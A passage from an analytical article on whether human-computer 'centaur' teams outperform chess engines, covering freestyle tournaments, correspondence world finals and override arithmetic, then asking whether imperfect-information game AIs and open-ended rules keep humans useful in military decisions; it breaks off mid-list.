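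Players knew less about their opponents in the main stage than in the final. In the main stage, the server announced each pairing at the start of the round, and Nickel played Mission Control without knowing whether it was an engine or a centaur. The ten finalists knew their opponents well in advance and could prepare for them. Nickel later wrote that centaurs had a clearer advantage in such all-play-all finals than in open tournaments with late pairings. Part of the humans' contribution was therefore their preparation before the game.

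In a guide that ChessBase published for the eighth tournament, the organisers concluded that human and machine together had proved considerably stronger than pure engines. That fits the finals better than the main stages. Shoresh and Loewenstein go further and write that a centaur consistently took the highest rank, which is wrong for the main stages and uncertain for the second final. Only the first six of the eight tournaments can test whether teams beat engines alone, because the rules barred automatic engine play from the seventh onward.

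### Regan's study of the moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the quality of the moves instead of the results. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he ran Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, on games from all eight freestyle tournaments and from engine-only events. He measured how often players chose Stockfish's top-ranked move and how much their moves lost on average by Stockfish's evaluation. He also calculated a scaled version of the average loss, because players make larger errors when one side is already ahead.

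His sample had 850 freestyle performances, each consisting of one entry's play in one event. He compared them with 849 performances by engines of the same period, about half from international computer tournaments and half from long matches run by a testing group called CEGT. If freestyle entries and engines had played equally well, each group would have filled about half the top places. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by agreement with Stockfish, but slightly under half when ranked by either form of average error.

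These findings are compatible, because agreement measures only how often a player picks Stockfish's move, while average error also depends on how much worse the player's other moves are. Suppose a team picks Stockfish's move 65% of the time and loses 0.3 pawns on each of its other moves. Its average loss is 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 pawns a move. An engine that agrees only 60% of the time but loses 0.2 pawns on each of its other moves averages 0.08, so it plays slightly better than the team despite agreeing with Stockfish less often.

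Measuring teams by how often their moves match an engine's may also overstate their skill. A team that compares several engines and plays the move they agree on will often match the judging engine too, whether or not the human had any good ideas. Regan recognized a related problem. An earlier version of his study used Rybka 3 to judge the moves, and many of the teams had used older versions of Rybka, so he repeated the work with an engine that didn't yet exist when they played, although an ancestor of it did.

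Other features of the comparison put the teams at a disadvantage. CEGT's engines, which kept freestyle from having the lowest error, had two hours for their first 40 moves. At the usual freestyle time limit, a team had 70 minutes. The freestyle sample also came from entire tournaments, in which many entries were pure engines, so the comparison is between freestyle and engine tournaments, not strictly between centaurs and engines.

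Regan's study has a direct link to the Pentagon through Tyler Cowen, who saw similar rankings while writing *Average Is Over*. Robert Work credited that book in April 2015 when he said that human and machine together always win. The study gives some support to the idea that human-engine teams were good, but none to the idea that they always win.

### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

The most direct comparison comes from the Freestyle Battle, an online tournament held in early 2014. Thirty entrants each played all the others, with 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. In each round they could either play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine usually did, three usually used an engine alone, and two always did.

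Nickel published the score between the two groups after 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs had 53½ points and pure engines 42½, from 24 centaur wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. His figures for colours make it possible to split the results:

| | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs with White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Centaurs with Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

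White has a small advantage from moving first, and the centaurs had White more often. If the colours had been equal, they would have scored about 54%, a small lead of roughly 30 Elo points. That lead could be chance. If each of the 37 decisive games had been a coin toss, the centaurs would still have won 24 or more about one time in twenty, and slightly more often given their extra games with White.

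The centaurs' extra wins came almost entirely from games with White, of which they won 37% and the engines won 21%. Both sides seldom won with Black. Nickel concluded that the centaurs were mainly better at exploiting an opening advantage, and that their superiority almost vanished without one. This fits the 2005 final and the defeat of Mission Control, where preparation had also contributed much to the result.

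The result depended heavily on which engine the centaurs faced. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on powerful hardware, and it scored even against centaurs, with four wins, 22 draws and four losses. Against all the other engines, centaurs scored 38½ out of 66, or 58%, so their whole lead came from those games. Thirty games are too few to show that humans added nothing against the best-equipped engine. Still, the results show that centaurs can outscore the average engine in a tournament without outscoring the best one, and a test for synergy has to compare the team with the best machine available to it.

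Some of the 11-point lead may also have come from extra computers and engines rather than synergy. Most participants ran their analysis on two PCs, and many compared two or three engines. Nickel himself listed extra computers among the centaurs' advantages. A fair test would give the same computers and engines to a program that combined their choices automatically, then see whether a team with a human did better. Nobody ran that test in the tournament.

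Human mistakes also lost points for their teams. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, listed five games in which a mistake had clearly changed the result. Three were mouse slips or wrongly entered moves, and one was an engine bug. He found ten more doubtful games, several of them also due to input errors. These games are few among the tournament's 435, but input errors could have erased some of an advantage of only about 30 points.

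The score is now often misreported. In a popular version, usually credited to Kevin Kelly's October 2014 essay in *Wired*, centaurs won 53 games and engines 42. Those numbers are points, with the half-points dropped, and they were counted with 11 rounds still to play. At that stage, centaurs had won 24 games and engines 13, and more than half the games had been draws.

Nobody seems to have published a final score between centaurs and engines, but the individual standings are available. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists Intagrand first with 20½ out of 29, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala of the Philippines. Intagrand was a team of four, including a specialist in opening books, while Alcala played alone (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014), so a larger team evidently helped less than one might think.

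### How a team can gain from an engine it cannot question

An engine gives a move and a score but no explanation that a human could argue with. The engines of 2005 to 2008 were at least as strong as most of their human partners, so it isn't obvious how the humans could have improved on the engines' moves.

One answer is that a person can help a team by knowing which adviser to follow when they disagree, even without being the better player. Suppose the stronger of two advisers is right in 55% of their disagreements. A manager who picks correctly 60% of the time does better than one who always follows the stronger adviser. But if the stronger adviser is right in 95% of disagreements, a manager who picks correctly 90% of the time makes the team worse. If all disagreements matter equally, the manager improves the team only by choosing correctly more often than the stronger adviser is right.

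Shoresh and Loewenstein, of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, built this arrangement from chess programs. One adviser was Maia, trained on human games to play like a person rated about 1900. The other was Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and when they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games from varied openings against a version of Stockfish.

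When the two advisers were nearly equal, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. Choosing between their moves at random scored in between, so merely mixing two styles did not help. A manager that used Stockfish to evaluate the two suggested moves raised the score to 48%, which counts as synergy here. Making the manager much stronger barely helped. The team never got past about 50%, although the strongest manager would have scored 94% choosing its own moves.

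The researchers attribute that ceiling to what they call the curse of knowledge. The expert evaluates a move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. But the weaker advisers have to play the later moves, and they may mishandle a position that would be excellent for the expert. A grandmaster makes the same mistake by recommending a brilliant but difficult attack to a beginner.

The best practical manager was given no chess instruction. It received only the board position, not the suggested moves, and learned which adviser to follow. During training, the researchers took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, played out the game after each suggestion, and rewarded the manager according to the results. It reached 54%. Its network responded to pieces under attack, so it had picked up some chess, but the researchers found no sign that it was predicting the advisers' moves. It seems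 to have learned what sort of position suited each adviser. This resembles ZackS's knowledge of how Shredder and Fritz judged different positions, and it supports the idea that such knowledge can be worth more than chess strength.

These results don't measure what people contribute, because no humans took part and Maia matches human moves only a little more than half the time. Freestyle players could also tell an engine to search a line further, rather than just choose between two suggestions. The manager that worked best was a program. The experiment therefore shows that combining two kinds of chess judgement can beat either one alone, but not that a person has to combine them.

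To find the most that any manager could achieve, the researchers also tested an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game, including the opponent's replies, which no real player could do. The oracle scored 80%, so even the learned manager had missed most of the opportunities.

They then paired the same Maia with stronger and stronger versions of Leela, and strengthened the opponent to match. After the first increase, both the expert and the learned manager still did better than Leela alone, but after the second and third, neither did. The oracle could still find considerable gains, because Maia's suggestion was sometimes better even when Leela was far stronger. But those occasions had become rare, and the other managers could no longer identify them.

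## What happened to the human contribution as engines improved?

The human contribution shrank until nobody could reliably measure it. By 2014, a grandmaster's help could not make up for using an engine six years out of date, and neural networks then took over much of the long-range judgement that people had supplied. People still team up with engines in correspondence chess, where they have days to think about a move, but nearly all their games are now draws. In the two most recent world championship finals, most of the few wins came from a clerical error, a withdrawal or a player's death.

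### A grandmaster with an old engine

In July 2014, a few months after the Freestyle Battle, two enthusiasts, Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson, tested whether a strong human could close the gap between a weaker engine and a stronger one. They had the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky play four games against Stockfish 5 with the help of Rybka 3, released in 2008. His account of the match, *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, gives Rybka's rating as about 3050 and Stockfish's as 3290. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and Stockfish played without an opening book. Naroditsky lost three games and drew the fourth.

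This match nearly tested Jason Matheny's later claim that a mediocre player with a mediocre computer can beat any top computer, though Naroditsky was a much better player than the claim requires. By FIDE's table, Rybka alone should have scored about 0.8 points in four games against an engine rated 240 points higher. Naroditsky and Rybka together scored 0.5. Four games are too few to show whether he helped or hurt, but he very probably did not add the 240 rating points needed to match the engine. If the two sides had been equal, and half the games between equals end in draws, the team would have scored this low only about one time in thirty.

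His notes are more informative than the score because they record when he followed Rybka and when he overrode it. Two of his overrides were good. In the second game he refused a pawn capture that Rybka recommended, only to avoid complications, and later analysis showed that the capture would have left him in serious difficulty. In the fourth he chose an opening that Rybka rated poorly and reached a position with the centre completely blocked. Stockfish then moved its pieces back and forth for some fifty moves, still evaluating its position as better, until the game was drawn by rule.

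Two of Naroditsky's other overrides were bad. By the middle of the first game he had lost faith in Rybka, and he closed off one side of the board when the engine correctly recommended opening it. In the third game he rejected a knight exchange that would have kept the position level. But two of his worst moves were ones Rybka had recommended. He played one "blindly" and lost a pawn for nothing. He played the other when he was tired, after Rybka had ranked it first only briefly, and threw away a probable draw. Naroditsky knew far more chess than the amateurs who won in 2005, but he still misjudged when to trust his engine.

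### Engines that taught themselves

The engines of 2014 still relied on evaluation rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, had no such rules. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, adjusting a neural network to favour the moves and positions that had led to wins. Wilkenfeld's 2019 essay *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* reports that AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. In a rematch of a thousand games, it won 155 and lost six. By FIDE's table, those scores correspond to leads of about 100 and 50 Elo points. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only a few hours of training, and it searched about a thousandth as many positions.

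Leela, an open-source program built in the same way, beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in the final of a leading engine championship in 2019. In a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, the American master Hal Terrie explained why such programs were different. If an older engine gave up a pawn for pressure that would bring a benefit twenty moves later, its evaluation rules counted mainly the lost pawn. The new networks learned from the results of whole games, so they could favour a type of sacrifice that usually works even when the benefit lay far beyond the moves they could search. Stockfish adopted a small neural network for evaluation in 2020 and kept its fast search.

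A network that judges long-term prospects does part of the planning that Kasparov and Work had assigned to the human, so the human has less to add. For human-machine teams, this mattered more than the engines' extra rating points. Wilkenfeld nevertheless repeats in his essay that human-computer teams are better than any computer alone, a few paragraphs before he describes AlphaZero. He cites no match in which a team beat one of the new engines.

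### The world correspondence finals

No later freestyle event seems to have given a usable comparison with pure engines, so correspondence chess is the best evidence left. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use any engine they like, and recent world finals have given them 50 days for every ten moves. Everyone who enters is in effect a centaur, so the results cannot show whether a team beats an engine alone. They can show whether some people still get more out of an engine than others do, because those people should win games.

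World correspondence chess champions used to win many of their games. Hans Berliner, who took the fifth world title in 1968 without a computer, finished with 12 more wins than losses. The results tables for two later events, ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* and *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*, show how far the champion's margin had fallen.

| World final | Years | How the title was won |
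|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 12 more wins than losses |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 6 wins in 16 games |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 wins in 16 games |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 wins in 16 games, on tie-break |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten players shared the title |

The number of wins halved between the 24th and 29th finals. The 29th began two years before AlphaZero appeared, so the decline started without neural networks, though they may have completed it.

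Even the two wins in the 32nd final make the human contribution look larger than it was. The champion, American chess writer Jon Edwards, was one of four players who finished on nine points, according to MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ*. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that in one win his opponent made a trivial blunder, almost certainly because he entered the wrong move. Edwards's second victory was over a player who apparently abandoned almost every game he had in the event, even where he stood well.

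That player, Steffen Bock of Germany, lost 13 of the event's 17 decisive games, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on chess.com. Of the 120 games without him, 116 were draws. One of the other four was decided by the clerical error, and The Spectator accepts only one as an ordinary win. So ordinary play decided between one and three of the 120 games, after more than two years of work by 17 of the best correspondence players in the world.

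The 33rd final was even closer. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 finished games in November 2023, all of them draws. A month later there were nine wins, because the three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov had died and his opponents received the points. ICCF records show a win over Dronov for Olaf Hesse, one of the ten eventual co-champions. Having an unfinished game against Dronov when he died is quite possibly what separated the ten from the rest.

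*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws in many tournaments at around 98%. The federation has been looking for ways to separate the players. In November 2025, 13 players, ten of them correspondence grandmasters, began a 78-game trial of a scoring system by the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0. A draw splits four points, 3–1 if one player ends with more material. This would measure some difference between players, but a small edge that an opponent can always hold to a draw is much less than the victories in Kasparov's story.

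Shuffled starting positions have not solved the problem either. A correspondence world cup final in Chess960 ended in June 2026 after nearly four years, and KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* reports that it took an additional tie-break to settle the standings.

### What Edwards thought he added

Edwards did not attribute his win to having the best computers. He told an interviewer in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that his new opening moves and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thought engines still fell short at planning within a fixed pawn structure, especially in the transition from the opening to the middlegame. His essay *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written after he won the title, gives three games as examples.

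In the first game, against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, a published opening manual gave castling as White's only move in one position. Engines of the time rated castling highly because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the extra pawn was worthless because Black would set up a blockade that White could never break. He moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame, and won it. The decisive move in the second game, from 2017, was a bishop move that at first seems to lose a piece. Edwards had prepared it before play began. A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played something else, so the idea can't have been obvious to professionals with engines.

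Both examples are convincing, and they fit what Nickel found in freestyle chess, where much of the human contribution was preparation. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* also describes opening research as joint work by the player and the engine. But Edwards says that these two wins came before neural networks and that everything has changed since.

Edwards's third example comes from the world final. Playing Sergey Osipov, he chose an opening that would keep the pawns fixed and made a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns down the board, then attack on the other side. The first step worked at once. The next took 37 moves by his count. He believed he could force the pawn one square further, but that would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another way, and the game ended in a draw on move 119. The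 Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying to win one game in the final, presumably this one.

Osipov's engines may have missed the plan when he let the pawn advance, or they may have correctly judged it harmless. The result fits the second explanation. In *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, Jackson Tomas wanted to believe that people still contribute but wondered whether Edwards's analysis would hold up against the engines of five years later. He had seen players spend dozens of hours with an old engine "proving" a win that Stockfish 15 quickly refuted. Edwards had a similar experience when he checked his cherished games from before the engine era with the new programs and found serious errors in almost all of them.

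### Why the wins disappeared

The harshest explanation is that people now make the team worse. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued this in a Reddit comment that avturchin (2018) reposted as *Gwern about centaurs*. He thought it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving until the human became "a net liability", and he called it irresponsible of Kasparov and Tyler Cowen to have encouraged complacency by suggesting otherwise. In his estimate, the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade. (The headline of the repost says that no useful combination of man and machine can last more than ten years in any field. The comment it quotes does not go that far.)

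A person who always plays the engine's first choice forms a team exactly as strong as the engine, apart from the time he uses and the mistakes he makes in operating it. With five days a move, the time hardly matters, and operating mistakes are rare. The 32nd final had 136 games averaging 42 moves, or more than 11,000 moves in total counting both sides, and The Spectator identifies one that was plainly a slip of the hand. But the field was so even that this one slip mattered as much as anything the players devised in two years. A participant in the US Chess thread recalled another event with 54 draws and a single win, which came when somebody blundered away a piece in an equal position.

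A person need not weaken the team much, provided he never interferes with the engine. But if he always defers, he is just an operator, and the team plays as the engine would alone, only more slowly. That removes the argument for including him. People also find it hard to defer all the time. Naroditsky knew his engine was stronger than he was, and he still overrode it when he lost confidence in it.

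A different explanation is that managing engines was a real job, but a program can now do it. The freestyle players were good at deciding which engine to believe, but once one engine is well ahead of the others, there is little left to decide. The best practical manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiments was itself a program. Adding computers would also replace some of the players' work, because a longer search finds the moves that players once reached by stepping through a line by hand. On this account, people lost a particular job, with no guarantee of another, rather than getting worse at managing engines. Gwern remarked a few years later that Cowen, whose book Work had cited, no longer brought up the idea of centaurs.

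The third possibility is that some people still add something, but chess results no longer show it. If both sides play well enough, the game is a draw however much better one of them is. Engines playing each other have the same problem, so their main championship starts games from deliberately unbalanced openings to produce wins. Suppose 2% of games between teams and pure engines had a winner, and the teams won three of those for every one they lost. The teams would really be stronger, but they would score only 50.5%, an advantage of less than four Elo points. It would take about 800 games, the equivalent of six world finals, to make chance an unlikely explanation.

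The draws therefore suggest that a person can improve a team's results only a little, though they don't prove that the human contribution is zero. Results are what matter to someone deciding whether to keep a person in the team. One player in the US Chess thread objected that people can play better after ten hours than after ten minutes, whereas engines improve little. That may be true, and it would explain why human ideas survived longest in correspondence chess. But correspondence players still draw, even with all the time they could want.

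### When an override helps

A team differs from its engine only when the person overrides it, so the whole human contribution comes down to whether overrides do more good than harm. Let *G* be the average gain when an override is right, *L* the average loss when it is wrong, and *q* the chance that it is right. The average effect of an override is then

*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*,

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

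If correctly overriding the engine adds 0.1 to the team's expected score in a game and wrongly overriding it subtracts 0.1, the person has to be right more than half the time for overrides to help on average. Against a near-perfect opponent, a slightly better move might add only 0.02, because the opponent will probably hold the draw anyway, while a bad move can still lose the game and might subtract 0.18 on average. The person then has to be right more than 90% of the time (0.18/0.20). As engines improve, there is less to gain by correcting them but just as much to lose by spoiling their play, so the person has to be right more often.

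Meanwhile *q* falls, even if the person is as skilled as before. Suppose a hypothetical player reviews 1,000 positions. He replaces half of the engine's poor moves with better ones and wrongly overrides 5% of its good moves. Only the engine changes from row to row.

| Engine's poor moves per 1,000 | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
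| 2 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

With the weakest engine, this player helps slightly if correcting an error gains as much as a false alarm loses. With the next engine he does considerable harm. His judgement is no worse, but there are fewer errors to find, and his false alarms far outnumber them. The table probably overstates his value, because the errors that remain in a strong engine are likely to be harder to see, and he would catch fewer than half of them.

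A person can stay useful for longer in two ways. One is to override the engine only in the kinds of position where it is known to be weak, such as Naroditsky's blocked centre. Edwards was looking for another such position when he fixed the pawns against Osipov. If the engine still goes wrong in a tenth of blocked positions, the first row of the table applies there, whatever the overall average. The other way is to check an idea with the engine before playing it, as Edwards did, which removes most of the false alarms. But the opponent can check ideas too, and both methods depend on the engine having weaknesses that a person can recognise.

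### What chess predicts for other fields

The history suggests that human-machine teaming is useful only for a limited period. That period begins when the machine is good enough to be worth consulting and ends when people can no longer tell its mistakes from their own. Its length depends mostly on how fast the machine improves. By Naroditsky's figures, the best engine gained about 240 rating points between 2008 and 2014, or 40 a year. If we assume that a person can help an engine until it is 400 points stronger than they are, then at that rate of improvement teaming stays useful for ten years after the engine draws level, which is roughly the decade that Gwern estimated for chess. If the engine gained 400 points a year, teaming would stay useful for only one year.

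Gwern estimated that human partners could improve on the best Go programs for a year at best. The champion Lee Sedol won a game against DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 by exploiting a flaw in its judgement. By the following year, its successors were so far ahead that Gwern doubted any human partner could help. He was guessing from how strong the programs looked, since the matches he mentions did not set human-machine teams against programs. Still, neither chess nor Go suggests that a field can count on ten years of useful human help.

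People still benefited from engines in another way, by learning from them beforehand. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, calls this "diachronic coupling": the machine contributes first, and the person later decides alone. Researchers have identified ideas in an engine's play that are absent from human games and taught them to people. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Wilkenfeld that players now consider moves they would once have dismissed as far-fetched, but warned that a player who relies on computer lines will find his brain does not "switch on" during the game. This augmentation can continue however strong engines become. It is a reason to train officers with machines, but not to prefer an officer's decision to a machine's.

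It is less clear whether the phase has to end in other fields. A commenter on avturchin's post objected that nobody can generalise from games with full information and a limited set of moves to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess either when they liked the result. This seems right as a point about consistency, and it applies equally to Work. Anyone who treats chess as a guide to war has to count the later results, which favour the machine, as much as those of 2005. If chess is not a guide to war, the two amateurs' success was never evidence about combat. But Gwern's reply doesn't show that other fields will develop as chess did.

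Chess was unusually easy for a machine to master without human help. The rules are complete, so a program can simulate the game exactly. Every game ends in an undisputed result, and a program can easily play millions of them, so AlphaZero could correct its own errors without a human pointing them out. The human player also has no information about the position that the engine lacks. Where these conditions fail, the machine's errors may stop becoming rarer while people can still catch some of them, and the phase in which people improve on the machine's decisions could last much longer. Hidden information alone is probably not enough to cause this, since programs have also learned poker through self-play. It matters more whether anyone can build a simulation accurate enough that what a machine learns in it carries over to the real setting.

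## Do hidden information and open-ended rules keep humans useful in war?

Hidden information does little to keep humans useful. Programs now beat the best human players at poker, at the board game Stratego and at a form of chess in which each side sees only part of the board. Open-ended rules and goals are a better reason to keep people involved, because somebody has to decide what counts as winning and notice when the machine's model of the war is wrong. But people can do some of this work before the fighting starts, so it only partly justifies giving them the final decision during combat.

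### Five differences between chess and combat

Combat differs from chess in at least five ways that could affect what a person adds to a machine.

| | Chess | Combat | Which partner the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side can see | The whole board | Its own forces, imperfectly, and some of the enemy's | Neither, judging by other games |
| Rules and legal moves | Fixed and complete | No complete list of what either side might do | The human, when something happens that the machine's model leaves out |
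| Goal | Checkmate | Political, often disputed, liable to change | The human, who has to choose it |
| Scoring | Win, draw or loss | Often unclear, sometimes for years | Neither, because both learn less from experience |
| Practice games | Millions, identical to the real thing | Exercises and simulations of doubtful accuracy | The human, unless somebody builds an accurate simulator |

In the 2010 essay that made the two amateurs famous, Kasparov contrasted chess with poker. He called chess a "100 percent information game", directly susceptible to computing power because both players have all the data all the time. Poker has hidden cards and variable stakes, so chance, bluffing and risk management matter. The essay behind the Pentagon's story therefore contained a reason to doubt that chess results carry over to war. But Kasparov did not think hidden cards would keep computers out, and he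 noted that poker programs were already doing better and better against strong humans.

Chess and war also differ in how results are scored, which is easier to overlook. What we know about centaurs depends on chess games having undisputed results. A defence ministry that wanted to know whether its officers' overrides did more good than harm would first have to agree on which overrides were right. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, observes that goals in war are ambiguous, contested and changing, and that armed forces tend to measure their own performance instead.

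Clausewitz is the usual source for two terms for uncertainty in war, fog and friction. Fog is not knowing where the enemy is, how strong he is or what he intends. Friction is the build-up of small mishaps, such as a lorry breaking down or an order arriving late, that makes an army perform worse than planned. In passages that Lindsay quotes, Clausewitz blames this on "countless minor incidents" that nobody can really foresee, and describes each war as "an uncharted sea, full of reefs".

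Much of the fog of war is hidden information of the kind found in games. A poker player doesn't know which cards the opponent holds, but knows the deck and could list every possible hand. Friction and surprise can be worse, because they may involve events that nobody had thought of.

### How a machine plays when it cannot see everything

Poker and Stratego are imperfect-information games, in which players cannot see everything relevant to their choice. An ordinary chess engine would play them badly because it searches for the best move in the position on the board, and with hidden information there may be no single best move.

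Suppose a convoy can deliver three loads before dark by a short road or two by a long one. The enemy can ambush only one road, and an ambushed convoy delivers nothing. If the convoy always takes the short road, the enemy will learn to wait there. The convoy does best by choosing at random, taking the short road 40% of the time. It then delivers an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 loads if the enemy ambushes the short road and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if the enemy ambushes the long one, so the enemy gains nothing by preferring either.

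The convoy should use the better road less than half the time, which few people would guess. If the enemy ambushes the short road 60% of the time, neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. Finding it takes arithmetic and no insight into the enemy's character, so humans have no special advantage in finding it.

Hidden information was difficult for machines because a program must consider what it would do in every situation the opponent might think it is in, and the number of situations grows with the amount of hidden information. Two-player Texas hold'em poker was manageable because a player can hold only 1,326 different hands. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) traces how programs reached superhuman play in the no-limit form of the game.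 A program called Libratus had beaten top professionals one against one by 2018, and its successor Pluribus had beaten them at tables with several players by 2019.

### Stratego, fog-of-war chess and a real-time war game

Stratego hides far more than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank is revealed only when it fights. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepMind's DeepNash, the first program to reach the level of human experts. It won 84% of its games against top human players, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind's New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in 'Stratego'*, but the best humans were still better.

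They no longer are. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a program called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars. It learned by playing against itself. To choose a move, it does the following:

1. A neural network guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces are, and the program draws a sample of likely arrangements.
2. It plays each candidate move forward under each arrangement and estimates how well it turns out.
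3. It raises the probability of the moves that did well, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He had time to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. He won one game. At the 2025 world championship, the program also played anyone who wanted a game, and won 38 of 40 games.

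Fog-of-war chess is the best test of whether hidden information alone would have kept humans useful in chess, because it keeps most of the ordinary game. Players see only the squares their own pieces occupy or can move to, and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million. It draws a few hundred from the list, computes a near-equilibrium plan for those, and keeps extending the plan until its time runs out. It uses Stockfish's evaluation network to judge positions. Running on consumer hardware, Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength, then beat the top-ranked player in the world.

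The full program, which used Stockfish's evaluation of positions, scored 82% against a version whose evaluation counted only pieces and visible squares. An evaluation learned with the whole board in view was therefore still very useful when part of the board was hidden.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays a game closer to combat. In Generals.io, an online war game, two players grow their armies and spread them across a grid, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Each player sees only their own squares and those next to them, and both move at once, every half second. The program trained for seven days on four graphics processors and then spent two months on the game's public ladder, where it came first in all ten weekly standings.

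One part of the program's network seems to track where the enemy general is hiding. Once the armies had met, but before the program had seen the general, that part pointed to the correct block of nine squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The researchers say they have not shown that the program relies on this part when it chooses its moves.

The table gives each program's score against the strongest humans it played. The last column converts that score to a rating gap, using FIDE's chess table.

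| Game | Human opponent | Wins–losses (draws) | Score | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15–1 (4) | 85% | About 300 |
| Fog-of-war chess | World no. 1 | 16–4 | 80% | About 240 |
| Generals.io | Mithraaaa, widely thought the best ever | 189–67 | 74% | About 180 |
| Generals.io | shimatetsu, joint top-rated human | 32–18 | 64% | About 100 |

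These matches set people against machines, so they do not show that a person would add nothing to the machine. If we roughly assume that a person can help a program until it is 400 points stronger, a human partner could still help in all three games. The gap in skill may be wider than the scores suggest, however, because chance plays a larger part than in chess and weaker players win more often. Nobody seems to have tested a centaur against any of these programs. In chess, the human contribution shrank after machines became stronger than people, and nothing in these results suggests that hidden information would prevent the same thing.

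### What fog in a game leaves out

The hidden information in these games has clear limits. Players of fog-of-war chess always know which moves they can legally make, and in Generals.io a public scoreboard shows the size of each side's army and territory. Obscuro can list every possible position only because the rules are complete. A commander could not finish such a list, because an enemy might arrive with a weapon that nobody knew he had, or a neutral country might close its ports.

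Lindsay argues that automation works in games because they have a clear goal and millions of past games to learn from, whereas wars are rare. The goal matters more than the past games. Neither Ataraxos nor the Generals.io program learned from human games. They needed a simulator instead. The one for Generals.io can run 42.8 million turns a second on a single processor, which is nearly 59,000 practice games of about 730 turns each, not counting the time the program needs to choose its moves. A shortage of past wars is therefore not an obstacle in itself. But Sokota and colleagues say their method is promising only for problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators", and the accuracy of a war simulator is in doubt.

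A simulator can include friction, but only the kinds its designers thought of. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers and gave each move a small chance of turning into a more violent one. Only the side whose move had changed knew it was an accident. This imitates an unauthorised attack or a garbled order well, and it makes friction much like a hidden card. A machine trained in such a simulator could learn to allow for these accidents, but not for mishaps the simulator left out.

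The software engineer David Parnas made a similar objection in 1985 to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. As Lindsay recounts, Parnas argued that the software had to contain assumptions about enemy weapons, that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of an attack, and that nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. People usually make up for such problems by repairing software as it fails. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

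The best reason to expect people to remain useful when the rules are open-ended seems to be that they can notice events that the machine's model does not cover. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because people also go to war with wrong assumptions and can be slow to drop them, as the American submariners in Robert Work's example were.

### Does cheaper prediction make judgement more valuable?

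People may also be useful for choosing the goal. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argue that AI will make the human element in war more important rather than less. They had set out the reasoning in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). In outline:

1. A decision takes data, prediction, judgement and action.
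2. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.
3. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so organisations will use more of it.
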